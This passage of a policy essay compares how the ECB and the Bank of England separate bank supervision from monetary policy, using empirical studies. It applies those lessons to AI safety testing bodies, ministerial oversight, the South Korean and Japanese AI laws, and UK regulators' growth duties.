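The chains also meet in the Executive Board, which controls the ECB's internal structure, authorises the more sensitive exchanges of information and settles disputes about access. One of its members is also Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board. The firewall therefore depends a good deal on the judgment of people who manage both sides of it.

Sharing support staff saves money, but those staff can also carry information between the two tasks. The ECB may have the same support staff, such as lawyers or IT specialists, work for both, and the restrictions in the table do not apply to what those staff exchange with either side.

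The European Court of Auditors' *Special Report No 29/2016* found that the ECB had set up a complex supervisory structure relatively quickly. But the auditors were concerned that the Supervisory Board did not control its own budget or staff, and that some departments served both monetary policy and supervision without clear rules and reporting lines to limit conflicts. They could complete only part of their assessment. Public Finance Focus' *Auditors claim ECB held back information for review of banking oversight* reports that the ECB withheld many documents the auditors considered necessary for judging how efficiently it managed supervision. The dispute was more about efficiency than about the separation of the two functions, but it shows how hard it can be for outsiders to check whether internal rules work.

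A legal study, *The ECB's Independence and the Principle of Separation* (Nika, 2020), raises a different worry. It accepts that the ECB supervises banks with a high level of independence, but argues that the current rules, including those on separation, put the independence of the ECB as a whole at risk.

### Britain's two changes of course

Britain has tried both arrangements. In 1997 a new Labour government gave the Bank of England the power to set interest rates, then decided to move bank supervision to a new body, the Financial Services Authority. Both decisions came in the finance minister's first month in office (Goodhart 1999, *Recent Developments in Central Banking*).

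The Bank had already become less attached to supervision. The collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) amid fraud in 1991 had damaged the Bank's reputation. Goodhart and Schoenmaker observed in 1993 that the Bank had come to view losing supervision with "some equanimity, or even relief". Supervisors are blamed when banks fail but get little credit for preventing failures, so a central bank may worry that supervision will erode the public trust it needs for monetary policy.

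The new arrangement ran into trouble in 2007, when the mortgage lender Northern Rock was short of cash and its customers queued to withdraw their savings. The Financial Services Authority supervised the lender, the Bank of England could provide an emergency loan, and the Treasury had to authorise the rescue. Critics blamed poor coordination among the three. The Authority also admitted that it had supervised Northern Rock badly, a failure that could have happened under any structure.

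Supervision returned to the Bank of England in April 2013, at first in a subsidiary and since 2017 under a statutory committee. The Bank now has separate statutory committees for interest rates, the stability of the financial system, and the supervision of individual banks and insurers. Each has its own legal purpose and includes outside members. The supervision committee's main purpose is the safety and soundness of the firms it supervises, with a secondary objective of growth. It makes its own decisions, whereas the ECB's Supervisory Board must send draft decisions to the people who set interest rates. But the separation is incomplete, because the Bank's Governor chairs all three committees.

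Whelan (2012) called the arguments for separation weak in *Should Monetary Policy be Separated From Banking Supervision?*, a note for the European Parliament, and wrote that the financial crisis had swung the debate decisively towards central bank supervision. The British episode only modestly supports this view. Spain and the United States also had banking crises, although Spain's central bank had been supervising Spanish banks and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, had been supervising many American ones.

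### Does combining the tasks help or distort them?

*Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?* (Peek, Rosengren and Tootell, 1999) provides the strongest evidence that the two tasks help each other. US examiners rate each bank from 1 to 5, where 5 means a high probability of failure, and keep the ratings secret. The three economists, who all had posts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, measured the share of US bank assets held by banks with the worst rating. They checked whether that share could have improved forecasts of unemployment and inflation by three private forecasters and the Fed's staff.

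It could have. When the share was one percentage point higher, forecasters tended to underestimate unemployment a year ahead by more than a quarter of a percentage point and overestimate inflation by 1.33 points. Public data on the health of banks did not account for the effect. The Fed's staff had no advantage over private forecasters, because the Fed's own confidentiality rules kept most of the staff who prepared the forecasts from seeing the ratings too.

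The members of the committee that sets interest rates had better access, and their votes from 1968 to 1994 appear to reflect it. Peek and colleagues estimated that as the share of assets in the worst-rated banks rose from 0.3% to 1.9%, the probability that a member would vote to tighten monetary policy fell from nearly 40% to under 10%. Weak banks did signal higher unemployment and lower inflation than the staff expected, which supports the explanation that members were responding to the economic outlook, but the votes alone cannot rule out that they were also protecting weak banks.

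A later test found smaller benefits. *Does Monetary Policy Affect the Central Bank's Role in Bank Supervision?* (Ioannidou, 2003) reports that Feldman and colleagues (2003) checked whether the ratings improved forecasts for periods outside the data used to build the forecasting model. They found that the ratings did not improve inflation forecasts and improved unemployment forecasts by at most 0.17 percentage points. Using the ratings would have moved the Fed's interest rate closer to the ideal one by only 0.04 to 0.12 percentage points.

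Even a large benefit would not prove that the central bank has to supervise banks itself, because a separate supervisor could send it the ratings. Peek and colleagues replied that ratings need interpretation. Examiners seemed reluctant to give the largest banks a 5, so a 4 for a very large bank sometimes meant what a 5 meant for a small one. Someone who received only the ratings, without being involved in supervision, might not know this. They called their evidence on this point suggestive, which seems fair.

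Ioannidou's study tested whether monetary policy distorts supervision. The Fed, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation all supervised American banks, but only the Fed also set interest rates, so the other two could serve as a comparison group. Ioannidou collected 1,013 formal actions from 1990 to 1998. Formal actions are legally enforceable orders and agreements that require a troubled bank to fix its problems. The study estimated how the probability of an action changed with interest rates, after accounting for the bank's condition and size and the state of the economy.

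When the Fed's main interest rate rose by one percentage point from its average of 5.56%, the probability that the Fed would take formal action against a troubled bank fell by about 22%. Interest rates had almost no effect on how likely the other two agencies were to act. Ioannidou suggests that the Fed may have been compensating banks for the pressure that higher rates put on them, perhaps because it feared that bank failures would hurt its reputation or spread to other banks.

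The comparison is good because all three agencies worked in the same country under similar procedures. Ioannidou also checked whether the agencies responded differently to recessions, or whether the Fed's banks were more exposed to changes in interest rates, and found that neither explained the result. The result held for most other measures of monetary policy but failed for one. However, about 86% of the actions came from a single banking crisis between 1990 and 1993, and banks could influence which agency supervised them through their choice of charter and Fed membership. The study also does not show that the Fed's leniency was harmful, since forcing a weak bank to raise capital when money is expensive may cause the failure the supervisor wants to prevent.

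The effect of structure is harder to isolate in international comparisons. Goodhart and Schoenmaker (1995), in *Should the Functions of Monetary Policy and Banking Supervision Be Separated?*, examined 104 bank failures. By Ioannidou's account, they found fewer failures on average in countries where the central bank helped supervise banks. They found no significant difference in how authorities dealt with failing banks, but rescues in those countries used less government money and more money from other banks.

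Their 1993 version covered 90 bank failures in 22 countries. Government money went into 3 of the 31 cases where the central bank had both tasks (10%), compared with 17 of the other 59 (29%). Commercial banks contributed in 32% of the first group and 22% of the second. Just under a third of each group ended in liquidation. Goodhart and Schoenmaker stressed that the sample was small and not random. They also thought that private rescues depended on a close-knit group of banks willing to pay for one another, so the structure of a country's banking industry may explain the difference better than the structure of its supervision.

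In 1995 they did not conclude that combining the tasks was better. Governments were increasingly using taxpayers' money for bank rescues, which strengthened the case for giving supervision to a government agency. But separating the tasks completely would be difficult, because the central bank was usually the only source of immediate cash.

Inflation data give more support to separation. Ioannidou cites research by Di Noia and Di Giorgio (1999) that found lower inflation where central banks did not supervise banks, even after accounting for the central banks' independence. *The architecture of supervision* (2019) used data from a large set of countries and found that combined structures were no more associated with price or financial instability than separate ones. Its evidence is only suggestive, but together with the earlier studies it gives little reason to expect either structure to be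 better everywhere.

### Oversight boards

An oversight board is a weaker form of functional separation, because it leaves the staff and chain of command as they are. In addition to its firewall, the ECB has an Administrative Board of Review, made up of five outside experts who may not take instructions from anyone. It reviews supervisory decisions within two months of a request. The Supervisory Board must consider the review board's opinion but may then propose the same decision again. Only those directly affected by a decision can request a review, so in practice the review board mainly protects banks from excessive strictness. If an AI body copied this design, a company could challenge a refusal to clear its model, but members of the public usually could not challenge a clearance.

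The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, by contrast, reviews whether government counterterrorism programmes adequately protect privacy and civil liberties. Congress made it an independent agency in 2007. Its five members need Senate confirmation and serve six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board can examine classified records and publish its findings, but it cannot stop a programme.

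Publishing findings can be enough when politicians are receptive. In January 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk, a majority of the board concluded that the programme lacked a viable legal basis and should end. Congress ended it the following year. The leaks, lawsuits and public anger also contributed, but the board gave legislators an assessment from people who had seen the secret evidence.

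In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's three Democratic members. One seat was already vacant, so only one member remained, and without its quorum of three the board could no longer issue reports as a body. In 2007 Congress had removed language that let members serve at the president's pleasure, but it had not required a reason for dismissal. Two of the dismissed members sued, and a federal judge ruled in their favour in May 2025, but an appeals court suspended the order. The Supreme Court's later decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* has made such claims harder to win.

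The administration left the board without a quorum by removing members, and did not have to abolish it or change its powers. The board had also lacked a quorum from early 2017 until October 2018, when vacancies went unfilled. A legislature that wants an AI oversight board to keep working in these situations could let members stay until their successors take office, and let the remaining members publish findings without a quorum. Neither change would protect members from dismissal, but the second would let the others keep publishing after a member is dismissed or a seat falls vacant.

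### What carries over to AI

Central banks are an imperfect model for AI because both of their tasks, keeping inflation low and keeping banks sound, serve the public directly. These tasks can conflict in the short term, but neither consists of helping particular companies grow. Promoting AI often means helping particular companies, as when a government invests in a national champion. In Ioannidou's study, the Fed became more lenient when interest rates rose. An AI body with an investment to protect would have a reason to be lenient at every release, so the effect on oversight could be larger than the one Ioannidou measured.

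Independence from ministers is a bigger difference. EU law forbids governments from giving the ECB instructions, which protects the people at the top of both chains from politicians. In a ministry, both chains end with the minister, and a firewall cannot stop the minister from pressuring the testers. British experience suggests that independence matters a great deal. When the government still set interest rates, Goodhart and Schoenmaker judged conflicts between the Bank of England's two tasks far less important than conflicts between monetary policy and politics. The EU AI Office, which both supervises and supports AI developers, is also part of a political institution, the European Commission.

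The ECB's firewall also protects binding decisions. A unit such as AISI makes no binding decisions, so its rules would instead need to protect the testers' access to models and their freedom to publish.

Several of the ECB's rules would still be useful. Under a non-objection rule, testers who decided on day 25 of the thirty-day review that they needed six more weeks would send the minister a draft decision, which would take effect unless the minister objected in writing. An objection period of ten working days would end after day 30, so the champion could release its model before the minister had to respond. The law would have to pause the release during the objection period or shorten the period to something closer to the ECB's 48-hour limit. It should also require the minister to publish any objection, with dangerous details removed, since the ECB's rules require written reasons but not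 public ones.

The information rules would probably work better if they were less symmetrical. Testers can use what the promotion staff know about companies' plans and computing power, and sharing it with them carries little risk. Passing test results the other way is riskier, because investment officials who see an early draft can start arguing about it before the testers have finished. Those officials could receive the results once the testers have settled their conclusions. Peek and colleagues' point about bank ratings also applies here. A report that a model gave a novice no useful help means little to someone who does not know how hard the testers tried to get that help from the model, so the testers should explain the results in person.

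An emergency exception would need a narrow definition, or a minister could call a trade summit an emergency and demand the draft. The ECB's decision (published on EUR-Lex) takes its definition of an emergency from a separate banking law, which the ECB cannot rewrite. Article 25 is similarly protected, because changing it requires unanimous agreement among the EU's member governments. A firewall inside a ministry would need its main rules in a statute to be comparably secure.

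## The case for keeping oversight close to the ministry that promotes AI

Some people accept a firewall that lets the minister overrule the testers. They want the officials who test AI to work beside those who fund it, and an elected politician to hear both and decide. The Canadian government took this view when it defended putting its AI commissioner in the industry minister's department. In Britain, a Conservative government set up AISI inside a ministry, and Labour has kept it under ministers.

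Supporters of this arrangement argue that testers inside a ministry learn of developments sooner and have more influence with ministers. They also argue that one department can weigh benefits and risks together and answer to voters for how it balances them. Creating a new body, in their view, wastes time and skilled people.

### Hearing about new models early

A developer that wants land, electricity or public investment has to tell the government what it plans to build and when. Industrial policy officials therefore often hear about a new model long before its release. In the release-date example, the investment officials would probably have known about the champion's model months before the thirty-day review began. Testers in the same building could have asked to start then, and might not have needed six more weeks on day 25.

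In October 2025, South Korea's science ministry signed a cooperation agreement with OpenAI on promoting AI, and in June 2026 the country's AI Safety Institute signed its own agreement with the company on oversight. In *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*, the journalist 박 (2026) described the second agreement as extending the first to safety. That is consistent with the case for keeping oversight close to the promoting ministry, but a company that wants government business has a reason to cooperate with the government's testers even if they work outside that ministry.

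Critics reply that the law can require officials and companies to share information. A statute could oblige the promoting ministry to tell a separate regulator whenever it learns of a planned model. Article 25 of Japan's AI law is milder, letting the government's AI headquarters request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations (Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025)). In South Korea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, Article 32 requires operators of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess their risks and send the findings to the science ministry. A legislature could instead require operators to send the findings to an independent regulator.

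Legal duties to share information work best for documents and definite plans. They are less likely to capture a company's passing remark that it is having trouble with its safeguards, so overseers probably still benefit from working in the same building as the ministry.

### Influence with ministers

Ministers see their own officials every week, and those officials can influence a decision before it is made. They might persuade a minister to make a grant conditional on a safety test. An outside regulator often comments after the minister has announced a policy, when changing it is embarrassing. In June 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a junior minister in both the business and technology departments, told the Lords that AISI shares its findings with the Home Office and the national security organisations (Hansard).

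Even inside government, test results do not automatically reach the people who need them. Japan's safety institute had been open for more than two years when the Cabinet Office, in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), listed as a future task a mechanism to connect the institute's results to ministries' rules, guidelines and operations.

The stronger objection is that outsiders cannot observe this influence. The public does not learn whether the testers privately persuaded the minister to delay the champion's model or were ignored, so Parliament cannot easily distinguish a respected unit from a powerless one. The influence also depends on who the minister is, so a new minister can stop listening without changing any rule.

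### Weighing benefits and risks in one department

Supporters argue that somebody has to weigh the harm a model might do against the good, and that voters should be able to remove that person. A minister responsible for both promotion and oversight has to consider both the harm and the good, whereas a safety-only regulator or an investment agency considers only one of them.

The fullest recent case for coordination came from the Institute for Government, a British think tank. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Rishi Sunak had created in 2023. Dunlop's *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* called this a mistake. It argued that DSIT had brought related policies together and could consider AI "in the round", alongside other new technologies, the infrastructure they need and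 the government's own digital strategy.

Burnham moved science and innovation to an enlarged business department, digital government to the culture department, and responsibility for AI, including AISI, to the centre of government. Dunlop pointed out that the AI minister now had responsibilities in two departments, and that neither contained the Government Digital Service or its AI incubator, which build digital tools for the public sector. Dunlop expected this to make coordinating work across government much harder.

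Dunlop is persuasive about coordination but says little about safety, and does not discuss testing or enforcement. Dunlop praises DSIT largely for supporting important industries, and acknowledges that it at first had little influence over other departments. Dunlop also acknowledges that the Government Digital Service struggled to change public services when it was in the Cabinet Office, so putting a team near the centre of power evidently does not guarantee results. Dunlop's advice to Burnham, to clarify who is responsible for what, would be equally useful to a government with a separate regulator.

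The argument from accountability has a different weakness. A minister who weighs both sides in private can announce a decision without revealing how much weight the risks received. In the last minutes of the Lords debate of June 2026, for example, Lord Harper, a Conservative who opposes a single AI regulator, asked why the Labour government had dropped its 2024 promise of binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Lloyd gave reasons for regulating AI where people use it, but did not say what had changed since 2024. The government was accountable in that a minister had to answer, but peers still did not learn how it had reached its decision.

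Elections are also an imprecise way to judge a single decision about a model, because people vote on many issues at once. Publishing the testers' advice alongside the decision would help, though officials might then write less candidly.

### The cost of moving teams

Dunlop says that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, through new IT, lost productivity and the alignment of civil servants' pay. The Institute for Government's earlier study, *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019), gave a lower estimate for an individual department of £15 million or more in direct costs, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity. Dunton, a journalist at Civil Service World, explains that the productivity figure is based on a fifth of the staff being 20% less productive for ten months, which is about 3% of the department's work for a year.

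An average of this kind may understate the harm to a small team of testers, which could lose most of its knowledge of a particular danger if a few people resigned. Delay also matters more in a field that changes quickly. Lord Tarassenko, who wants to make AISI a statutory body, told peers after DSIT's abolition that such reorganisations take a year and that "12 months is an eternity in AI". By his count, developers produce three generations of advanced models in that time (Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*).

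These costs are a good reason not to reorganise often, but a weaker reason to keep testers in a ministry. AISI had to move in 2026 because it was part of a department that a prime minister could dissolve. A statutory regulator might have moved to a different minister while keeping its staff, pay and computers. Creating one would also be disruptive, though less so if Parliament transferred an existing team intact.

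### Leaving AI to existing regulators

Many opponents of a new regulator want existing ones to regulate AI when a hospital, bank or employer applies it to a particular task. Lloyd argued in the Lords that AI is a general-purpose technology whose risks depend on the application, and that existing regulators understand their industries, consumers and competitors. Regulators also have different legal duties, such as an energy regulator's duty to consider carbon emissions, so identical AI rules for every industry may not be best.

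Harper proposed a short law that would require existing regulators to apply common principles for AI, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation. Harper kept the proposal short partly to avoid repeating the years of argument over the Online Safety Act. Lord Markham, another Conservative, defended the previous government's plan to begin without legislation. Markham called AI "a winner-takes-all world" and feared that strict domestic rules would leave Britain at the mercy of countries without them.

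Lord Young of Acton thought companies already had a commercial reason to take safety seriously, and cited Anthropic's decision to let AISI test its Mythos model. He preferred international rules, negotiated through trade agreements and starting with the United States. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, by contrast, argued that a company more interested in profit might release a model similar to Mythos, which Anthropic had chosen not to release publicly because of its dangerous capabilities.

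The British government has begun to put the point-of-use approach into practice. In January 2026 it wrote to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. Lord Holmes of Richmond asked what would happen in a field with no competent regulator, and how people who encounter AI in health care, education and the tax system would get consistent treatment. Lloyd answered that consistency is not always the most important principle, and mentioned that data protection law and the Online Safety Act already apply to AI across many industries, but did not explain who would cover fields without a competent regulator.

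Existing regulators can act quickly when a problem falls within their expertise. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that South Korea's data protection authority suspended new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025, almost a year before the country's AI law took effect. But the authority's concern was personal data, which it already regulated. No single industry's regulator is responsible for dangerous capabilities in an unreleased model.

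### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan have both put promotion and safety into one AI law. The table compares the two laws.

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| In full effect | 22 January 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Purpose | Protect rights and dignity, improve quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness (Art. 1) | Promote AI research and use, to improve lives and develop the economy (Art. 1) |
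| Central body | Council under the president (Arts. 7–9) | Headquarters of all ministers, chaired by the prime minister (Arts. 19–24) |
| Promotion | Science ministry supports technology, standards, training data and data centres (Arts. 13–15, 25) | Government supports research, shared computing, skills and education (Arts. 11–15) |
| Safety | Duties on transparency, very large systems and high-impact uses (Arts. 31–35) | Government guidelines (Art. 13); study of harmful cases, followed by advice (Art. 16) |
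| Enforcement | Science ministry can inspect companies (Art. 40); fines of up to 30 million won, about $21,000 (Art. 43) | No fines |

South Korea's arrangement is more concentrated. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains that the science minister coordinates AI policy, enforces the law and is responsible for running the AI Safety Institute (Article 12). The institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory.

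Combining the two jobs lets the Korean government reward safety with public contracts. Companies do not have to assess how a high-impact system affects people's fundamental rights, but Article 35 requires government agencies to give priority to products that have been assessed. A standalone regulator could carry out the same assessments, but it could not offer contracts unless the law gave it influence over purchasing.

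The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, supports the single national strategy in South Korea's AI law but not the law's central control of regulation. Under Article 8, when the presidential council recommends changing a law, the ministry concerned must make a plan to carry out the change. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that health, finance and transport authorities know the risks in their sectors better and should write and enforce the rules. It also warns that combining strategy, promotion and regulation in one law makes mistakes in any of them more damaging.

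So far the Korean government has done more to expand promotion than to enforce the safety rules. Parliament added new support for the industry before the law took effect, and measures to increase public-sector use of AI followed on 21 July 2026 (Shin & Kim, *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026)). The science ministry promised at least a year without fines and, according to the news site DigitalToday, planned to investigate companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or serious national damage. The ministry also opened an early review of the law, and a group began drafting amendments in September (이, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (2026)).

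This gentle start does not prove that promotion has weakened oversight, because governments often give companies time to adjust to a new law, and ITIF had recommended a grace period. The ministry's budget raises more doubt about how much influence the safety side has gained by working there. Its spending plans for 2027, which a member of the National Assembly obtained in October 2026, included more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion for safety and trust, a 224-fold difference (박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). Some gap is expected because data centres cost far more than testers, but this one is still very large.

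Japan's AI law relies on persuasion. Article 3 calls for both a more competitive AI industry and measures against misuse, including transparency. The Cabinet Office staffs the headquarters. Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry.

The plan of July 2026 repeats the government's aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It also promises the safety institute more technical staff and better facilities, and calls for the institute to evaluate advanced models for threats to national security. The Cabinet Office leads this work with the internal affairs and economy ministries, and it also leads much of the promotion of AI. Supporters of keeping oversight close to promotion can reasonably cite the plan as a sign that ministers who want more AI may also want better testing.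 But the institute's findings would have limited force against an uncooperative developer. Under Article 7, companies must cooperate with the government's measures, but the law has no penalty for those that refuse.

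## The case for independent regulators with a duty to support growth, and its record

South Korea and Japan leave ministers to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. Some reformers would instead give that job to an independent regulator with a legal duty to support economic growth. Ministers could not then overrule the regulator to help a favoured company, and the regulator would have to consider the people harmed by delays.

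Supporters of a growth duty worry that a safety-only regulator would be too cautious, because the public blames it for accidents and seldom for delays. Kingman and Vadera (2026), in *Taming Leviathan*, describe a similar imbalance across British government. Politicians face constant pressure to regulate, but the cost falls on businesses, consumers and public services instead of departments' own budgets. The number of UK regulators has grown by more than 30% since 2000, and the smallest firms spend about eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. These figures do not show that the rules cost more than they are worth. Kingman and Vadera also give examples of regulation that helped growth, such as Open Banking, which required large banks to let customers share account data with competing services. Open Banking had about 17 million users by April 2026.

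A growth duty could also be more predictable than a minister's judgment. Parliament would decide in public how much growth should count, and the regulator would apply the same test to every company. In the release-date example, the regulator would have to consider what six more weeks of testing would cost the economy. The state's stake in the champion would matter much less, because the duty would be to support the whole economy rather than one company. The regulator would also have to count the economic cost of an accident, which could put customers off AI altogether.

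Kingman and Vadera would rather simplify regulators' duties and create a body at the centre of government to challenge new rules and press regulators on their performance. They have a point about simplicity, because a regulator with many duties can defend almost any decision by choosing which duty to stress.

### How strongly the law can word the duty

British law uses two strengths of growth duty, and Singapore's law has a third.

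| Strength | Who has it | Key words | What it would mean on day 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have regard | Regulators covered by the Deregulation Act 2015 | "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth" | The regulator must consider the cost of six more weeks, but may still take them |
| Secondary objective | Britain's main financial regulators | "as a secondary objective" | The regulator must look for a way to protect the public that delays the release less |
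| Equal objective | Monetary Authority of Singapore | "to grow Singapore as an internationally competitive financial centre" | The regulator may accept more danger in return for enough growth |

The Deregulation Act's growth duty took effect in 2017. It requires regulators to consider, in particular, the importance of acting only when needed and in a proportionate way. A court can overturn a decision if the regulator did not consider growth, but the regulator decides how much weight to give growth in each case. Under official guidance, the duty does not justify pursuing growth at the expense of necessary protections. In 2024 the government extended the duty to Ofcom, Ofgem and Ofwat, which regulate communications, energy and water respectively.

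The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put a similar duty on the data protection regulator. The regulator's principal objective is to secure an appropriate level of protection for personal data and to promote public trust in how organisations use it. It must also have regard to the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, along with matters such as crime prevention and national security, where it considers them relevant. An earlier bill, which lapsed before the 2024 election, would also have let ministers set the regulator's strategic priorities, but Parliament left that power out of the 2025 Act.

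The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created the secondary objective, which took effect on 29 August that year. It applies to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Both must facilitate the UK economy's medium- to long-term growth and its international competitiveness, particularly that of the financial sector. They must do so in line with international standards and while pursuing their main objectives, such as the soundness of banks.

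That ranking is hard to apply because safety is a matter of degree. A bank with more capital is nearly always a little safer, and so is an AI model after another week of testing. If the regulator had to exhaust every possible gain in safety first, it would never reach its secondary objective. It therefore has to decide how much safety is enough, which the statute does not specify.

Some politicians want to go beyond a duty to have regard to growth. Luke Murphy, a Labour MP, proposed a bill in March 2025 to make growth a statutory objective for regulators (Parallel Parliament's *Regulators (Growth Objective)* (2025)). Giving growth equal rank with safety would at least make it explicit that the regulator may trade some safety for growth. But it would also move that choice from elected politicians to officials, even though the reform is meant to let Parliament set the balance.

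### The first trial, before the financial crisis

Britain tried a milder version of this design in banking after the Financial Services Authority took over bank supervision from the Bank of England. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 required the Authority to have regard to seven matters, including "the desirability of maintaining the competitive position of the United Kingdom", but did not make growth one of its objectives.

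British banks failed in 2007 and 2008, but neither of two official reviews put the main blame on the competitiveness provision. The Authority's internal audit of its work on Northern Rock, published in March 2008, blamed thin staffing, too little contact with the bank and weak oversight by managers. A year later the Authority's new chair, Adair Turner, published a wider review in which he blamed a belief that markets generally correct themselves and that a bank's own managers are best placed to judge its risks.

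The Authority's 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland put more emphasis on politics, describing sustained political pressure on supervisors to use a light touch and keep London competitive. Tony Blair, for example, had complained as prime minister in 2005 that businesses saw the Authority as a serious hindrance. The Treasury came closest to blaming competitiveness itself, suggesting in its 2010 consultation on replacing the Authority that excessive concern for competitiveness had helped make light-touch regulation the accepted view. Parliament left the competitiveness provision out of the new regulators' duties, which took effect in 2013.

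The reviews did not trace any particular supervisory decision to the provision. It was one of seven duties and probably could not have produced light-touch supervision by itself. Politicians were also asking for that approach, and many regulators abroad shared the same beliefs. But the duty may have made the political pressure harder to resist, because an official who wanted stricter supervision had to answer an argument that Parliament had written into law.

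### What the financial regulators have changed since 2023

The new objective is stronger than the old provision, and the two financial regulators have relaxed several rules since it took effect:

- On 31 October 2023 they removed the cap on bankers' bonuses.
- On 29 July 2024 the FCA introduced simpler rules for companies listed on the stock market, which no longer need a shareholder vote on many large transactions. The FCA acknowledged that this would mean more risk for investors.
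- On 17 January 2025 the PRA postponed Basel 3.1, a set of international rules on bank capital, by a year to January 2027.
- In October 2025 they cut the time that the most senior bankers must wait for their full bonuses from eight years to four.

The PRA has also tried to reduce paperwork. It planned to cut banks' reporting at the end of 2025, and estimated that this would save them £26 million a year.

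The timing makes it difficult to credit the objective with all of these changes. The government had announced the end of the bonus cap in September 2022, almost a year before the objective took effect. The listing changes grew out of a review that the Treasury commissioned in 2020. The Basel delay is better evidence, because the PRA named competitiveness and growth as considerations when it announced the decision. But it also cited uncertainty about when the United States would adopt the same rules, which might have persuaded a regulator with no growth objective to delay too.

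The House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee examined the new objective in its June 2025 report, *Growing pains*. The committee acknowledged some progress but concluded that a risk-averse culture at both regulators was still holding back the industry. It also criticised slow or inefficient processes and the cost of compliance, and wanted better measures of what the regulators were achieving. Much of the committee's evidence came from financial firms and their trade bodies, which know these costs well and would gain if the regulators reduced them.

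If the committee is right, after two years the secondary objective had changed the regulators' culture less than Parliament hoped. That would reassure people who fear that such a duty quickly turns a regulator into a promoter, but disappoint the duty's supporters. Parliament may also find it harder to monitor the regulators in future. In June 2026 a group of peers complained that a new financial services bill would drop the Lords' role in overseeing them (Norman (2026), in *Peers round on Labour for 'eliminating' financial watchdog oversight*).

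### What the older growth duty has achieved

*Regulating for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, examined the 2017 duty. Of the 56 regulators that answered its survey, 71% said they had taken specific steps to carry out the duty. Some had added growth to their assessments of new rules, and others gave it more prominence in their decisions. The data protection regulator launched an online tool in 2024 that 6,000 businesses have used to write privacy notices.

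Ofgem gave the auditors the most substantial example. It said the growth duty had contributed to its decision to speed up £28 billion of investment in large electricity transmission projects, so that the grid could meet new industrial demand. Because that decision was about when to build power lines, it offers little evidence of whether a safety regulator with the same duty would clear a product that it would otherwise have held back.

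The survey also relies on the regulators' own accounts, which the auditors did not check. The business department, which is responsible for the duty, cannot supply the missing evidence because it has no definitive list of the regulators the duty covers, and only 18 responded when it asked for voluntary reports in 2024. The National Audit Office could not conclude that the duty had made a material difference to growth. Almost half of the regulators did not know how their sponsor department defined growth.

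More importantly for safety, ministers want regulators to become less risk-averse but have not asked departments to state how much extra risk they would accept. The auditors gave mortgages as an example. If a regulator relaxes the rules on what borrowers can afford, more people can buy a home, but more may also lose one. Without guidance on acceptable risk, an AI regulator would have to guess which risks ministers would excuse if an accident followed.

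### Ministerial pressure without a growth duty

In the winter of 2024–25, ministers began pressing regulators much harder to support growth. On 24 December 2024, Prime Minister Keir Starmer and senior colleagues wrote to some regulators asking for ideas. The FCA replied on 16 January 2025 with about 50 measures, and asked ministers to agree how many failures they would accept in return for more risk-taking. The PRA announced the Basel delay the next day.

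On 21 January the government replaced Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers and enforces competition law. He was less than three years into a five-year term. His interim replacement was Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Rachel Reeves, then the finance minister, said it was time for somebody who shared the government's mission and strategic direction.

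Ministers did this without changing the CMA's statute, which requires it to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. Within weeks the CMA had promised to complete straightforward merger reviews in 25 working days instead of 35, and to cut the talks before a formal review from 65 working days to 40. Bokkerink's departure cannot explain the whole change, because the CMA's chief executive had already announced a review of its approach to mergers in November 2024. By then, however, ministers had been publicly calling for regulators to take growth more seriously.

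The episode weakens the evidence that both supporters and critics of a growth duty favour. Regulators that became friendlier to business after January 2025 may have been responding to ministers, whatever their statutes required, so neither side can simply attribute the changes to the duty. The clearest evidence about the financial regulators' objective would come from the sixteen months before the Christmas letters, but ministers were already asking for reform then.

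A well-drafted growth duty might even protect a regulator from this kind of pressure. The regulator's head could tell a minister that Parliament had already set a test for weighing growth, and that the regulator had followed it. This would work only if the minister could not redefine the test or replace the head for applying it too strictly.

Since then ministers have made the pressure more systematic. In October 2025 the government announced a stronger growth duty, more independent reviews of regulators and a public dashboard of their performance (Regulation Tomorrow's *The government announces stronger duty for regulators to prioritise growth* (2025)). By July 2026 ministers had agreed "Growth Goals" with regulators and reviewed the performance of every regulator they considered key to growth, and they planned to hold these reviews twice a year (the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan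 Progress Report* (2026)).

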